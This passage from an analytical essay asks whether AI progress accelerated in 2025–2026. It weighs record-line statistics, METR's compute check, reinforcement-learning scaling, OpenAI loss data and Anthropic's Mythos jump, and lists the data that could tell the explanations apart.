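A record line hides such differences because its slope is always the slope of the company in the lead. Suppose company A speeds up from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and company B from 8 to 16 in late 2025. If B is 2 points behind when it speeds up, it needs a year to overtake A. The record line rises from 14 to 16 points a year in late 2026, so B's doubling appears a year late and looks like an increase of 14%. A chart of B alone shows the doubling at the right time, but part of B's progress is catching up, so extending its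 line to the whole industry would be a mistake.

Fitting a separate trend line for each company takes more data than most companies provide. In Epoch AI's table, the record for non-reasoning models moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four times from May to December 2024. Anthropic's only entries in that period were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are four months and 4.3 points apart. The uncertainty interval for the second score alone spans 8.9 points. The slope for one company is therefore much less certain than the slope for the pooled record.

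METR's compute check does not answer nostalgebraist's argument. If Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where it had a higher return, b or c could rise while total training compute kept growing at the old rate. Two of METR's own caveats also favor that argument. METR thinks that the early baseline may be too low and that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025.

But this explanation accounts better for the start of the acceleration than for its continuation into October 2026, when METR had evidence that some growth rates had risen further. A move into reinforcement learning raises growth only for a limited time, and dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again. We think a late start in reinforcement learning is a good candidate for the cause of the October 2025 break, and that AI assistance became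 more important during 2026. We cannot determine from the public data how much each contributed.

OpenAI has had a second break, at least in pretraining, a few months after Anthropic's, which also makes it harder to assume that each company sped up only once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

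That ratio is probably less reliable than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, the data may not correct for the longer tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the data would hide some of the early progress and make the old slope too flat. The change in tokens could not by itself produce a break in 2026. Like Anthropic's scores, these losses also need to be plotted against compute to show whether OpenAI trained much larger models or found better methods.

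### A jump with Mythos, or a steeper slope

The shape of the break is also disputed. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new family above Opus, which had been the company's largest. Anthropic then fitted a line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, lay only 1.0 point above it.

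Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the large jump in AECI score into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. Todd's estimate, also from the AECI score, is about 40 hours. The two estimates differ by about a factor of two, so little can be concluded from a single model.

Todd considered four explanations at the time. Mythos could be a fluke or a sign that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model could have learned general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible, and noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

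The compute explanation fits the size of the jump surprisingly well. If b is 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a jump of 5.8 points needs 10^(5.8/8) = 5.3 times the compute the old trend would have supplied. But a model's price is a poor guide to its training compute, and the lower return measured for Llama 3.1 would require more than ten times as much compute as the old trend. In the general formula, a training run with this much extra compute is a step in x, which raises the score once, whereas a lasting increase in g raises the slope.

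dprkay points out that METR's statement about the growth of training compute may not rule out a step of this kind. A fivefold step within one year would double that year's g, so METR should have noticed it if the later models stayed at the higher level. If Opus 4.7 and its successor were below the long-run trend in compute, Mythos could stand out among its neighbours without being above it.

dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart under several assumptions. A line with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, makes the factor 1.69. These are visual comparisons without a formal test, and a jump adds another adjustable number. The table shows why the choice is hard, using an old slope of 15 points a year and a jump of 6 points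 in April 2026.

| Path after October 2025 | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year, if the path continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No break | 15 points | 15 points |
| Jump only | 21 | 15 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 26 | 24 |
| 1.9 times the old slope from the start | 29 | 29 |

METR's estimate of two years' progress in one corresponds to about 30 points, well above the path with only a jump. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a step at Mythos and no other change, but argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. That seems right for METR's central estimate, but at the lower end of its interval the first year's gain would be 22.5 points, hardly more than a jump alone would give.

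The slope also depends on which family of models an analyst follows. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's line since the break rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes cannot both last, because the lines were 4.8 points apart in April 2026 and would meet after about eight months. Opus may have been catching up because Anthropic could train it on Mythos's outputs (distillation). If so, part of its steep slope reflects progress that Mythos had already made, and the line through the best models better measures the company's pace.

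### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic already has most of the necessary data. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks", along with where it stands relative to its safety policy. The table lists what the analysis would need to include for outsiders to test each explanation.

| Explanation | Change in the formula | Excluded by METR's compute check? | Most useful data |
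| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster growth in training compute | Higher g | Yes | Training compute per year |
| Unusually large run for Mythos | One step in x | Only partly | Training compute of each model, including Opus 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning at scale | Higher b or c | No | Compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, separately |
| More staff or experiments | Higher c | No | Researchers and experimental compute per year |
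| AI assistance | Higher c | No | Speed of similar projects with and without AI |
| Choice of models or tests | Error in y | No | All models on new tests, dated in the same way |

Anthropic could also run experiments that do not depend on a trend line. It could train small models with its methods of October 2025 and of October 2026, using the same compute for both. Any difference in performance would come from the change in methods. Repeating this at several scales would show whether the newer methods also have a higher return on compute, which would separate b from c. To find out how much of the progress in methods came from AI, Anthropic could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with an older one, then compare how much compute their results save. This comparison would understate AI's effect if both teams relied on tools that AI had already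 improved.

Future scores will also help distinguish the explanations, but more slowly. If reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, growth should fall back once its gains run out. If AI assistance did, growth should hold or rise as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment. The two most similar possibilities, a slope of 29 points a year and a jump followed by a slope of 24, are hard to tell apart. With eight models a year and a scatter of 2 points, the standard error of the slope is about 2.4 points a year after one year and 0.9 after two.
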